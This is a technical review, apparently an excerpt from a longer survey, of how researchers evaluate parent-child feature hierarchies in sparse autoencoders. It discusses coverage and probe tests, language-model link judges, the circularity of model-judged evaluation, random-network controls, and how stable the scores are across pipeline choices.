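| The child does everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child share the work equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The parent does everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training doesn't favor any of the three, so it can easily produce a parent that is unrelated to its child. Tree SAE training discourages this. It would favor a parent that represents the child's concept by itself, a possibility that Cao and colleagues acknowledge, but a parent with several different children presumably can't do this for all of them.

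Tree SAE's design makes good links more likely but does not guarantee them, and Cao and colleagues list the pairs that still violate the reconstruction condition as a limitation. Because links can fail this condition, testing it is more informative for this kind of tree than measuring coverage, which is perfect by construction.

They also checked ordinary SAEs, which are not trained to meet either condition. For 100 parents, they ranked the 20 children with the highest coverage. Children nearer the top generally passed the probe test more often. This suggests that the two conditions tend to pick out the same pairs, and that the reconstruction condition is not just a by-product of Tree SAE's training.

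Passing this test establishes that the parent is active whenever the child is and that the parent's direction is part of how the model represents the child's concept. Human-sounding words cannot have influenced the result, because no language model had to recognise the concept or approve the pair. But features can share content without one being a special case of the other, so a racket feature under a tennis feature might well pass too.

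### Testing for side effects and reading examples

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane et al., University of Chicago, June 2025) builds the parent-child links into the SAE, which makes most link statistics useless. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 child features, and only one child can be active at a time. Siblings therefore never overlap and coverage is perfect by design, whatever the features mean.

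The design follows a theory from earlier work that a language model represents a category such as "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a direction for what makes a corgi different from other dogs. The reconstruction condition is based on the same theory. Muchane and colleagues look for problems that a good hierarchy should reduce and then read examples, but they don't test individual links against the theory.

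They avoid general-purpose automated label scores, which they consider misleading, especially for abstract features, and they cite work that applied SAEs to untrained language models. One of their substitutes is a test for the absorption that Chanin and colleagues described. It measures how much of the information about a word's first letter a single feature fails to capture. Their design shows less absorption than a standard SAE, and its absorption grows more slowly as the dictionary gets larger.

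Luo and colleagues ran a related test and got a more mixed result. At 16,384 features, absorption was 0.078 in their tree and 0.156 in an independently trained SAE. At 2,048 features, it was slightly higher in the tree (0.017 versus 0.012).

First letters make a good test case because a word's spelling determines the right answer, so no judge is needed. But success with spelling doesn't guarantee that a "dog" feature will stay active on corgis. The test also measures only whether general features stay active on all the cases they should cover, not which children they have, so an SAE could do well on it even if the children of its "dog" feature were all about furniture.

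The other substitute is a check for duplicate features. A standard SAE sometimes learns one feature for a French full stop and another for an English one, when a single general feature would do. Muchane and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German. For each version, they listed the eight most active features on the last token. They then compared the lists for two languages and counted the features that appeared in only one list, which can range from 0 to 16.

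| Languages | Hierarchical SAE | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| English and Spanish | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| English and German | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| French and Spanish | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| French and German | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Spanish and German | 7.5 | 9.3 |

The hierarchical SAE does better for all six pairs of languages. English and French share about 3.8 of their eight features in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the standard one. A language model is used only to translate the text, and both SAEs receive the same translations, so how it categorizes concepts hardly affects the comparison. The result suggests that the hierarchical features depend less on a particular language's words, but it doesn't show that any given child feature belongs under its parent.

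Muchane and colleagues rely on inspection to test the links between parent and child features. They display the texts that most strongly activate a parent and its children, and conclude that "hierarchical semantics are clearly emerging". One parent responds to question words and has children for "what", "where" and "who". Another responds to US states and has a child for Midwestern states. In both examples, the children are clear special cases of the parent.

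Other examples need a more generous reading. A "marriage" parent has children for marriage, engagement and divorce, but divorce is not a kind of marriage. A "Bay Area" parent has a child for Stanford, a place within the region. An "airports" parent has children for US airports, airport size and the word "airport". One parent responds to words that sound like "pay" and has a child for the letters "Pey", which the SAE uses to represent the name of the creator of the Smurfs.

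All of these groupings make some sense, but judging them by eye is a weak test because someone looking for a connection between two sets of texts can usually find one, whether it is a kind, a part, a place, a stage of life or a sound. Muchane and colleagues chose examples in which the child features were strongly active, and they don't report how many links they examined or how many they would reject. They did publish an interactive notebook with hundreds of features, so readers can look beyond the selected cases. A fairer test would be to mix a parent's real children with children taken from other parents, and check whether readers who aren't told which is which can tell them apart.

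### Good links and human categories

Grandien and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed requirements for a meaningful feature hierarchy, so a "good link" can mean different things in different papers. We can compare the tests by asking which bad links each would accept and which good links it would reject. Cao and colleagues observed the coverage and reconstruction results for the political words and the high reconstruction rank for "Monday". The other entries are predictions based on how the tests work.

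| Proposed link | Coverage | Reconstruction condition | Link judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Republican" and "Democrat" under time words | Passes | Fails | Should fail |
| "Monday" under numerical prefixes | Should fail | Passes | Should fail |
| "Lily" under a "female names" feature that has lost it | Fails | May pass | Should pass |
| Time in general under "today and tonight" | Should fail | Should fail | May pass |

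The results for "Lily" differ because coverage tests the damaged feature, while the judge compares the concepts. The failure on coverage matters more to someone who wants to steer a model by adjusting a whole branch, because turning the parent up or down would do nothing on "Lily".

Passing coverage, reconstruction and a judge that also had to name the parent would be good evidence that a child feature is a special case of its parent, though it might still be only a part or an aspect of the parent. No published experiment applies all three tests to the same links.

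A tree might not follow human categories even if every link passes. These tests check one parent-child pair at a time, so a tree that puts "today" under daily words and a tree that puts it under adverbs could both pass every test.

The tests also ignore missing links. People would expect "midnight" to be among the parts of a day, but if a tree left it without a parent, there would be no link to test. Leaving difficult features out can even improve the statistics. When Luo and colleagues forced every feature to have a parent, the Hamming distance rose from 21.3 to 24.0. They reasonably prefer the tree with gaps, since a forced link is often a bad one. But a branch could consist entirely of good links and still omit half of what people would put there.

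Coverage and reconstruction compare parts of an SAE with each other, so neither can show how people group things. Only the link judge, Qwen3-Max, provides anything like a human standard, because it learned from human writing. Its verdicts may well resemble people's, but Luo and colleagues report no human verdicts to compare them with.

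## The circularity argument and the replies to it

Many automated evaluations rely on a language model's verdicts and have no human verdicts to compare them with, which some critics call circular reasoning. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) makes the strongest form of this argument. It argues that when one language model evaluates another's output, the evaluation is the same kind of judgment as the thing it is supposed to justify. It concludes that the justification is "circular by construction" and that neither a better model nor a better-calibrated evaluator can fix it.

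That paper is about AI agents. Applied to feature trees, the argument has four premises:

1. The tree comes from the activations of a language model that learned from human text.
2. The labels come from a similar model, which can answer only in human words.
3. A third such model approves the labels and the links.
4. Models that learned from similar text share habits of description.

The approval may therefore show only that the models share these habits. This objection applies only to the evidence, and the tree could still follow human categories.

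### Testing the premises

The tree comes from a model that learned from human text, but this is also a reason to expect the tree to be human-like. If the model learned human categories from that text, a tree built from its activations could follow them. That common origin is not a flaw in the evidence, but it would be a problem if the tree and its judge shared something that people lack.

Learning from human material doesn't guarantee human categories either. In one of Grandien and colleagues' image trees, for example, angels appear under "birds". The SAE can also add its own distortions. The pressure for sparsity produces the category "female names except Lily", which no one wrote into the training text.

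An explainer limited to human words can still describe a category that nobody uses, such as "female names except Lily". The greater danger is that an explainer asked for a short label will choose a category that already has a name. For example, a feature that responded to "Hates" in film titles was labeled "third-person singular verbs". People, rather than a language model, annotated the diagram of the published "time" tree, but this hardly reduces the circularity, because the annotators brought their own categories.

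Not all of the tests rely on a model's approval. Qwen3-Max, the link judge, approves links, but a scorer only makes predictions, and the probe test of Cao and colleagues has no model that approves anything.

There is good evidence that models share errors, at least on questions with known answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) summarizes an earlier comparison of more than 350 models, which found highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate ones, even across providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), nine judges graded free-text answers to hard questions from 14 subjects, and all nine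 tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

But sorting concepts is a different task from answering exam questions. These results make it plausible that models share groupings that people would reject, but they don't measure how common such groupings are.

### Four kinds of dependence

"The models are similar" can mean several things, and the published pipelines don't all have the same problems.

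Shared training text affects every pipeline in which a language model makes the judgments. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-Max come from different companies, but they presumably learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so switching to another company's judge removes little of this dependence. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM* (2026) notes that two models might agree because they reasoned independently, saw the same benchmark questions in training, or inherited similar ways of deciding from shared training methods. Agreement alone cannot distinguish these causes, so the paper proposes studying the pattern of the models' errors. For a feature tree, this would mean finding links that models approve and people reject.

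Labels can also depend on the tree. An explainer given the parent label "time" may describe the child as "a more specific time expression", and the two labels will then fit together even if the features don't. Standard label scoring avoids this because the explainer receives texts for one feature at a time. The link judge of Luo and colleagues also avoids it because it receives only texts, not labels. But the people who annotated the published diagrams may well have seen the trees, since "longer timescales" makes little sense as a label unless you know that its neighbour is "daily timescale". Readers who find the tree natural may be responding partly to labels that someone wrote to fit together.

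Another dependence arises when the explainer and the judge are the same model or come from the same family, because both might understand a vague label in a way that a person would not. Delisle and Tan avoided this by pairing models from different companies. Luo and colleagues' link test has no explainer, and its judge, Qwen3-Max, is from a different family than Gemma, one of the two models they studied. The judge is from the same family as the other model, Qwen3-4B, but they report only activation statistics for that model's tree.

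It is unclear how much a judge's scores depend on whether it is related to the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges gave especially inflated scores to models from their own provider or family. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found no such effect. Its judge, DeepSeek v3.2, gave scores about 0.12 higher than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did, whether or not the answers came from a DeepSeek model. The same paper had four judges grade 41 answers and treats their strong agreement (correlations of 0.79 to 0.91) as validation, although shared tendencies among the judges would also produce strong agreement.

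Research on search engines has the same problem. Developers train some search systems on relevance labels written by language models, and language models may then grade the results. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) calls this circularity particularly concerning, but notes that the size of such biases is largely unmeasured.

Finally, researchers may keep a tree, prompt or label because it scored well. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing labels for a feature, tests them with specially written prompts and several metrics, and refines them in a loop. The refined labels improve on labels written in one attempt. But once the agent has used a metric to choose a label, a high score on that metric is no longer an independent check of the label.

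Luo and colleagues chose two of their training settings, the weight of the constraint loss and the rate at which children replace parents, based on how well parents and children matched and how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations. Their Hamming distances may therefore look slightly better than they would have if they had ignored that match. They don't report choosing anything by Qwen3-Max's approval rate, but they also don't explain how they arrived at the model's prompt.

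*HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) shows how to guard against selection. Zhang derived a prediction about when an SAE should merge a general concept with its special cases, then tested it on families of concepts from WordNet, a database in which people have arranged word meanings from general to specific. Zhang chose a statistic using some of the families, then applied it unchanged to families not used to choose it. The correlations weakened slightly, from −0.681 to −0.605 in one layer of a small model and from −0.933 to −0.914 in another. Zhang also compared the real families with 500 randomized ones and got a p-value of 0.002, the lowest that 500 draws allow. A researcher could test a link judge the same way, by choosing the prompt using one set of links and reporting the judge's verdicts on another.

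### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a tree can be one of three kinds. A human-like tree follows categories that people use. A tree that is orderly only to models has consistent groupings that language models recognise but people would not choose. A disordered tree consists mostly of arbitrary links. We start by considering the three equally likely, and then the tree passes a test in which a language model is the judge. The chances of passing are invented:

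| Kind of tree | Probability before the test | Chance of passing | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Orderly only to models | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Disordered | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

We use Bayes' rule to calculate the last column. We multiply each starting probability by the chance of passing, then divide by the sum of the three products so that the results add up to 1.

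A human-like tree is 0.80 / 0.30 ≈ 2.7 times as likely to pass as a disordered one, so a pass is decent evidence against disorder. This ratio, called a likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a result favours one possibility over another. A human-like tree is just 0.80 / 0.75 ≈ 1.07 times as likely to pass as one that is orderly only to models, so a pass barely separates those two.

Adding more judges of the same sort does little to distinguish a human-like tree from one that is orderly only to models. Passing ten fully independent tests would favour a human-like tree over a disordered one by about 18,000 to 1, but would favour it over a tree orderly only to models by less than 2 to 1. If the judges share tendencies, their tests are not independent and both figures are too high.

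The starting probabilities affect the conclusion more than the test result does. Someone might think that learning from human text makes a human-like tree twice as likely as one that is orderly only to models. After a pass, their odds rise from 2:1 to about 2.13:1. Their view may be reasonable, but the test adds almost no support for it.

The circularity argument therefore depends largely on the 0.75 figure. If judges usually rejected groupings that people would not make, the figure might be 0.20, and a single pass would favour the human-like tree by 4 to 1. This is plausible, because a judge exposed to a lot of writing about birds might well reject a grouping that puts angels under them. To estimate the figure, researchers would have to collect trees that people find unnatural and count how many the judge passes.

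### Checking a source against itself

Philosophers have a similar problem with the senses. We trust sight partly because it is usually right, but we have to look to find that out. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines someone who reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. You could check by looking yourself, asking another person to look, or examining a photograph, but each of these relies on somebody's eyesight. After many such checks, you might make a track-record argument, which says that most beliefs based on the senses have been true, so the senses are reliable.

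You can accept the argument's premises only if you already trust the senses in practice. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. The argument isn't circular in the simplest sense, because its conclusion doesn't appear among its premises.

Alston argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. On many theories of perception, a belief that rests on sensory experience in the normal way is justified unless there is some reason against it, even if nobody has first proved that the senses are reliable. The argument's premises can therefore be justified, and they can support its conclusion. But the argument can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts the senses, because that person won't accept the premises. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* identifies further limits on such arguments and concludes that accepting Alston's view has more serious drawbacks than he thought.

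Even on Alston's view, approvals from model judges give someone who doubts those judges no reason to change their mind, and people who raise the circularity argument usually do doubt them. Circularity is also harder to excuse for link judges than for the senses. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to draw on that same source. Sense perception is plausibly basic, so we may have to accept some circularity there. A link judge is not basic, since researchers can compare its verdicts with people's. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* therefore goes too far in claiming that calibration cannot help, because calibrating a judge against human verdicts brings in evidence that the judge did not produce.

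In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without ever having checked it. Whenever the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right again. After many readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. She seems to have learned nothing about it, because a broken gauge would have passed the same test. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen raised the related problem of "easy knowledge": if we may trust a source before having any reason to think it reliable, it seems too easy to then conclude that it is reliable.

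A pipeline would repeat Roxanne's mistake of checking a fuel gauge only against its own readings if a language model labelled a parent and child feature, then confirmed the link between them from those labels alone. Label scoring avoids this because it tests labels against real activations, which can show that a label is wrong. Luo and colleagues' link test falls between the two. The texts given to Qwen3-Max depend on real activations, so a bad link can look bad, but no independent check shows whether the model's verdict is correct.

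### Lessons from psychological testing

Psychologists evaluate a test by comparing it with a standard called the criterion, which is often imperfect. It can fail through criterion contamination, in which the test results influence the criterion. If teachers know their pupils' intelligence scores before they rate the pupils' ability, the ratings will tend to agree with the scores even if the test is poor.

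A link judge's assessment would be circular if the judge read labels written with the tree in view, but Qwen3-Max doesn't have this problem. Shared training text creates a less direct problem, in which the tree and the judge agree because the same text influenced both.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports something close to this. Language models answered a questionnaire about themselves, and both people and other language models rated samples of their behaviour. The model judges' ratings tended to match the models' self-reports, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Response length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm did not explain the match. A researcher without human ratings could easily have concluded that the questionnaire was valid. Model judges can also rely more heavily than people on a crude cue. Their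 ratings of wordiness correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss criteria that are no better than the test they are used to check. Suppose psychologists use a psychiatrist's ratings to check whether patients who count the dots in a figure are compulsively rigid. The psychiatrist may have called a patient rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter, which could be just as poor a sign as counting dots. If several such tests agree with the psychiatrist, Cronbach and Meehl conclude only that they all measure "some common factor".

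Likewise, the activation statistics and Qwen3-Max's approvals may agree because the features form a real hierarchy or just because they share a topic.

Cronbach and Meehl decide between such explanations by looking for results that only one of them predicts. In their example, scores on a test correlate with palm sweating in students who hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores are unrelated to career aims, values and social class, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. Testing a link judge on siblings would help decide between explanations in a similar way.

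Their discussion of coaching applies to labels that an agent has refined. If coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Refinement has improved a label if the refined label helps a person predict where a feature will be active, but if it helps only the scorer used during refinement, the label has just become better suited to that scorer.

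Researchers also need to agree on what they are measuring. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on others and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that a test measures aggressiveness may convince one and not the other. Researchers could disagree in the same way about placing "racket" under "tennis", which Grandien and colleagues accept but the definition in Luo and colleagues' prompt may exclude.

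Cronbach and Meehl argue that a poor criterion can still be useful. The first evidence for thermometers was that they roughly agreed with people's sense of hot and cold. Thermometers then proved more consistent than that sense; for example, different samples of a material melted at almost the same reading. Eventually the thermometer became the standard, and the human sense became a minor check. Cronbach and Meehl describe this as lifting ourselves by our bootstraps "in a legitimate and fruitful way". Unlike Roxanne, the scientists kept finding new facts that could have counted against the instrument.

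We could come to trust a feature tree in this way too, even if a language model judged it first, but the new facts would determine what we could trust it to describe. If turning down a whole branch changed the model's output as the tree predicted, we would have reason to think the tree describes the model well. To learn whether it also describes human categories, we would need to test whether it predicts something about people, such as which words they group together.

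### Three replies

Defenders of automated evaluation can point out that activations are independent of the explainer and scorer, since neither can make a feature activate on a text. This is a strong defense of the claim that a node can be described in words.

The reply also defends part of the claim that a child is a special case of its parent, because coverage and probes depend on measurements that can count against the claim, and sometimes do. In every SAE that Grandien and colleagues tested, a substantial number of parent-child groups had a parent whose activation fell as its children's rose. But activations don't fully establish what the features mean. In the SAE with built-in links, parents and children were consistently active together, yet the parents were typically more specific than their children. The reply doesn't defend the claim about human categories, because a feature's activations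 contain no information about how people sort things.

Another reply is that a language model is a good stand-in for people because it learned from what they wrote. If most people think of a morning as part of a day, that should be clear from their writing, and a model is trained on far more of it than any rater could read. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites evidence for this view. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. Other researchers found that models given the same instructions as expert raters produced consistent ratings. But reliability varied with the property being evaluated and the raters' expertise, so a result for one task may not hold for another.

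This is the only one of the three replies that could save the claim about human categories, and it would also support a link judge's verdicts on special cases. But a high rate of agreement is not enough. Suppose a model judge agrees with people on 90 of a tree's 100 links. It would be wrong about the other 10, which are the links that decide whether the tree is human-like or orderly only to models. Link verdicts also provide little evidence about a tree's overall arrangement.

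Comparing a model's work with experts' work has its own difficulties. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI research agent to explain what the parts of a language model do in six tasks that experts had already analysed. The agent's explanations looked competitive with the published ones, but Haklay and colleagues warn that reproducing published findings has important limits as a test. One worry is that a language model may have read the published explanations during training.

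The remaining reply is that people are biased too, as the psychiatrist with the desk blotter was. They get tired, and an official-looking label can sway them. This is true, so researchers shouldn't treat human ratings as automatically better. A person's guess about where a feature is active has no more authority than a model's.

Human categories are different, because the claim is about people's judgments. If most people put tomatoes with vegetables, a tree that follows human categories should too, even if botanists disagree. A wish to please the researcher or a suggestive label can still bias people's answers, but researchers can reduce these biases by hiding the labels and the tree. The reply doesn't rescue any of the three claims. It is a reason to design human studies carefully, but it doesn't make the model's approval any stronger as evidence.

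### Where the circle closes

The circularity is only partial, as one link from the "time" tree shows. The feature "day" sits under "daily timescale". We can measure whether the label "day" predicts the child feature's activations, and how often the parent feature is active at the same time. No language model can change these results, so this part of the evaluation is not circular.

Whether "day" is a special case of "daily timescale" depends partly on what the two features represent. Probes can provide some independent evidence, but any part of the judgment that researchers leave to Qwen3-Max is still circular.

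The tree also separates "day" from "week", which it places in the branch for longer timescales. Many people might group the two together as units of time. If the only evidence for the tree's arrangement is that language models rate it favorably, the argument is completely circular until someone finds out how people sort these words.

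## Control experiments: random networks, changed pipelines and changed judges

Researchers can study this dependence before they ask anyone to sort words. They can keep the scoring fixed and change something that should matter a great deal, such as whether the network under study has learned anything. They can also measure how far the scores move when they change a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the wording of a label.

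### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). They compared each trained model with four altered versions. Some of the changes involve the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer.

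| Version | What changes | What remains of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | The parameters are those the model had before training | Nothing |
| Randomized, including embeddings | Random noise replaces every parameter, with the same average and spread as in each trained weight matrix | Only the overall scale of the parameters |
| Randomized, excluding embeddings | The same, but the trained embeddings stay | What the model learned about individual tokens |
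| Noise control | The trained model gets a fresh random embedding every time a token occurs | All the layers, but no token looks the same twice |

Heap and colleagues used the same scoring throughout, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Their main measure was fuzzing, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

For the largest model, the results for the trained network and the three randomized networks overlapped, while the noise control performed close to chance. Detection scoring gave similar results. Results for the other model sizes were broadly similar, with the randomized networks closer to the trained one than to the noise control.

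There were exceptions. Randomized versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, though the gap between randomized and trained models narrowed as the models got larger. Bricken and colleagues also found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. And when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for a one-billion-parameter model on far too little text, the scores fell sharply in the later layers, so the scores do depend on some relevant factors, including the amount of training text.

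It may seem odd that a random network has describable features at all. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz + noise, where z lists which things are present and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

This is still a sum of a few directions, now the columns of WD. In the simplest case, z records which token is present. Even a random embedding gives "papers" the same numbers every time, so an SAE can find a direction for "papers". The noise control removes this consistency, and the scores collapse. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but small simulations by Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure survives these too. The simulations also suggest that random networks may make their activations sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

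In one of their published examples, a feature in a Step 0 network was active on the word "papers". The explainer connected it with written documents, although one of the texts was about abrasive papers. In another example, a feature in a fully randomized network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the explainer described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. That network had learned nothing and the feature was responding to a string of letters, so the human category came entirely from the explainer.

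Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average label scores missed. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. With logarithms to base 2, a feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over "morning", "afternoon", "evening" and "night" has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the randomized models, it tended to be lower and did not show this rise. Some features of the trained network had both high entropy and a high label score, so one label could describe the many different words they responded to. In the randomized networks, features that responded to many words generally had poor labels.

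Heap and colleagues recommend treating label scores as useful but insufficient, running randomized baselines routinely, and developing direct measures of how abstract a feature is. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained network than in a random one.

Readable nodes in a feature tree can therefore come from the text alone. A random network could easily supply a "tonight" feature, and the label "the word 'tonight'" would pass even a test on near misses because it would be accurate. A node such as "daily timescale" is harder to get this way because it has to group several words. But if the random network keeps the trained embeddings, words with similar uses may start with similar embeddings, and the random layers may preserve some of that similarity. A tree built on such a network might put "today" beside "tonight" even though the network's layers had learned nothing.

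That would undermine the claim that the layer under study organises these concepts, but it would not make the tree any less human-like, since the embeddings would reflect how people use words. A random network is therefore a good control for what a network has learned, but it can't replace a comparison with people.

### Changing the texts, the explainer and the wording

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked how much a feature's score depends on the feature and how much on choices made by the researcher. They studied SAEs from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, aiming for about 250 active features per experiment. Each experiment varied one thing:

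- the collection of texts, or corpus (two general collections called the Pile and C4, Wikipedia, and computer code);
- the random draw of 10 activating texts from the 100 strongest, repeated five times;
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases);
- the SAE design (standard, BatchTopK or Matryoshka).

Every run used Gemini Flash as the scorer, so the experiments don't show how changing the scorer would affect the results. They also didn't measure label length as a separate source of variation.

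To compare features with everything else, the study uses the intraclass correlation:

ICC = (variance between features) ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance within features is how much the same feature's score moves when the researcher changes, say, the explainer. An ICC near 1 means that differences in score mostly reflect the features. An ICC near 0 means that they mostly don't, and sampling error can push the estimate slightly below 0. In this table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

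| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of texts | 0.18 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Changing the explainer or paraphrasing the explanation affects detection results much less than changing the set of texts. This is mildly reassuring about circularity, because the scores don't depend heavily on one explainer's choice of words. But Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, and van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that this may make wording seem to matter less than it does.

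They also divided the variation among the five choices. These are the percentages for Pythia and Apertus:

| Source | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 60 / 46 | 38 / 39 | 48 / 29 |
| Draw of texts | 20 / 17 | 50 / 47 | 11 / 8 |
| Explainer | 11 / 9 | 5 / 5 | 11 / 6 |
| Paraphrase | 8 / 13 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 57 |
| SAE design | 1 / 15 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |

Each column adds up to about 100% without any share for the features, so this table only compares the choices with one another. These percentages come from the paper's appendix, and some differ from those in the main text. In both versions, the four pipeline choices together have a much larger share than the SAE design.

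Not all of this variation is error, since a feature for programming terms may behave differently on Wikipedia than on code. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both mostly general web text. A low ICC can also mean that the features in the sample were about equally easy to describe, so there was little real difference between them to detect.

The 50% share for draws also needs caution, because it may not be typical of other pipelines. Across the five draws on Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Bad luck with individual features should mostly cancel out in an average over more than 200 of them, so something shared by all the features in a draw probably changed as well. In one case, five draws produced nearly identical labels for the same feature, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that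 the texts used for scoring caused the variation.

Average detection scores were much steadier, at 0.611 to 0.629 over the five draws. But that range of 0.018 is wider than the 0.015 that was the largest gap Luo and colleagues found between their tree and independently trained SAEs of the same size. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and scales, but gaps this small could easily come from the choice of texts. Scores for individual nodes are even less reliable. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, so one scoring run isn't enough to tell which of the eight nodes in the "time" tree has the clearest meaning.

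Fuzzing performed poorly throughout, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, so measurement noise might have hidden some of the difference between trained and random networks. That noise probably doesn't explain their whole result, because fuzzing clearly distinguished the noise control and detection gave similar results. Van der Ben and colleagues' average fuzzing scores on Pythia-160M were also only about 0.53 to 0.57, barely above guessing, so their version of the test may be part of the problem.

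The proposed remedy is to repeat the scoring with several draws and report how well the results agree. This would add little work to any study of feature trees.

### Explainers that can read the network

The explainers described so far all worked from texts. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, instead gave the explainer the feature's direction, inserted in place of a word's embedding. They trained several explainers to describe SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, using existing Neuronpedia labels, and tested them on 1,550 features held out from training.

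They proposed that a model has privileged access to itself, meaning that it can learn to explain its own internals better than other models can. The results support part of this idea. All scores are out of 100, and the last column shows how closely each model's activations follow Llama 3.1 8B's, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Explainer | Agreement with existing labels | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, whole activations | Similarity to Llama 3.1 8B |
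|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 0.00 |

The "whole activations" column gives scores for descriptions of everything in a token's activations, a kind of input the explainers had not trained on. When Llama 3.1 8B is the target, it explains itself better than Qwen3 8B explains it on every measure, and better than the much larger 70B model does on whole activations. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative, does about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself. When Gemma 2 9B is the target, a version tuned to follow instructions does much better than Gemma itself, scoring 57 against 43 for agreement with existing labels. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than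 from being the same model.

An explainer might also do well on a similar model because the two share habits of description, without reading the activations any better. One comparison helps to separate these explanations. The 70B model needs a learned conversion to read directions from the smaller model. On whole activations, it scored 12.6 when the conversion started out random and 33.8 when Li and colleagues first trained the conversion to line up the two models' activations. The 70B model started with the same verbal habits in both runs, so the gain can be explained by real access to the activations but not by those habits.

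The models also learned to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some activations or removed a hint from the input. Qwen3 8B predicted the effect of replacing its own activations exactly 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 8B predicting the same effects. The gap was larger for removing hints, 83% to 58%. These comparisons don't include a close relative of Qwen, so we can't tell from them whether access depends on being the same model or just a similar one.

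This kind of access would help support the claim that a node can be described, because the label would depend on the feature and not just on a sample of texts. The labels would still reflect human categories and the tendencies of the model that wrote the training labels. The explainer that interprets a network best may also be a poor stand-in for people, because it resembles the network, and a test of human-likeness needs to avoid that resemblance.

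### A judge from another developer

Using a judge from a different developer could remove any favouritism towards a model's own family, although the studies described earlier disagree about how common such favouritism is. It does less to remove shared errors, because a comparison of more than 350 models found that even models from different providers make some of the same mistakes.

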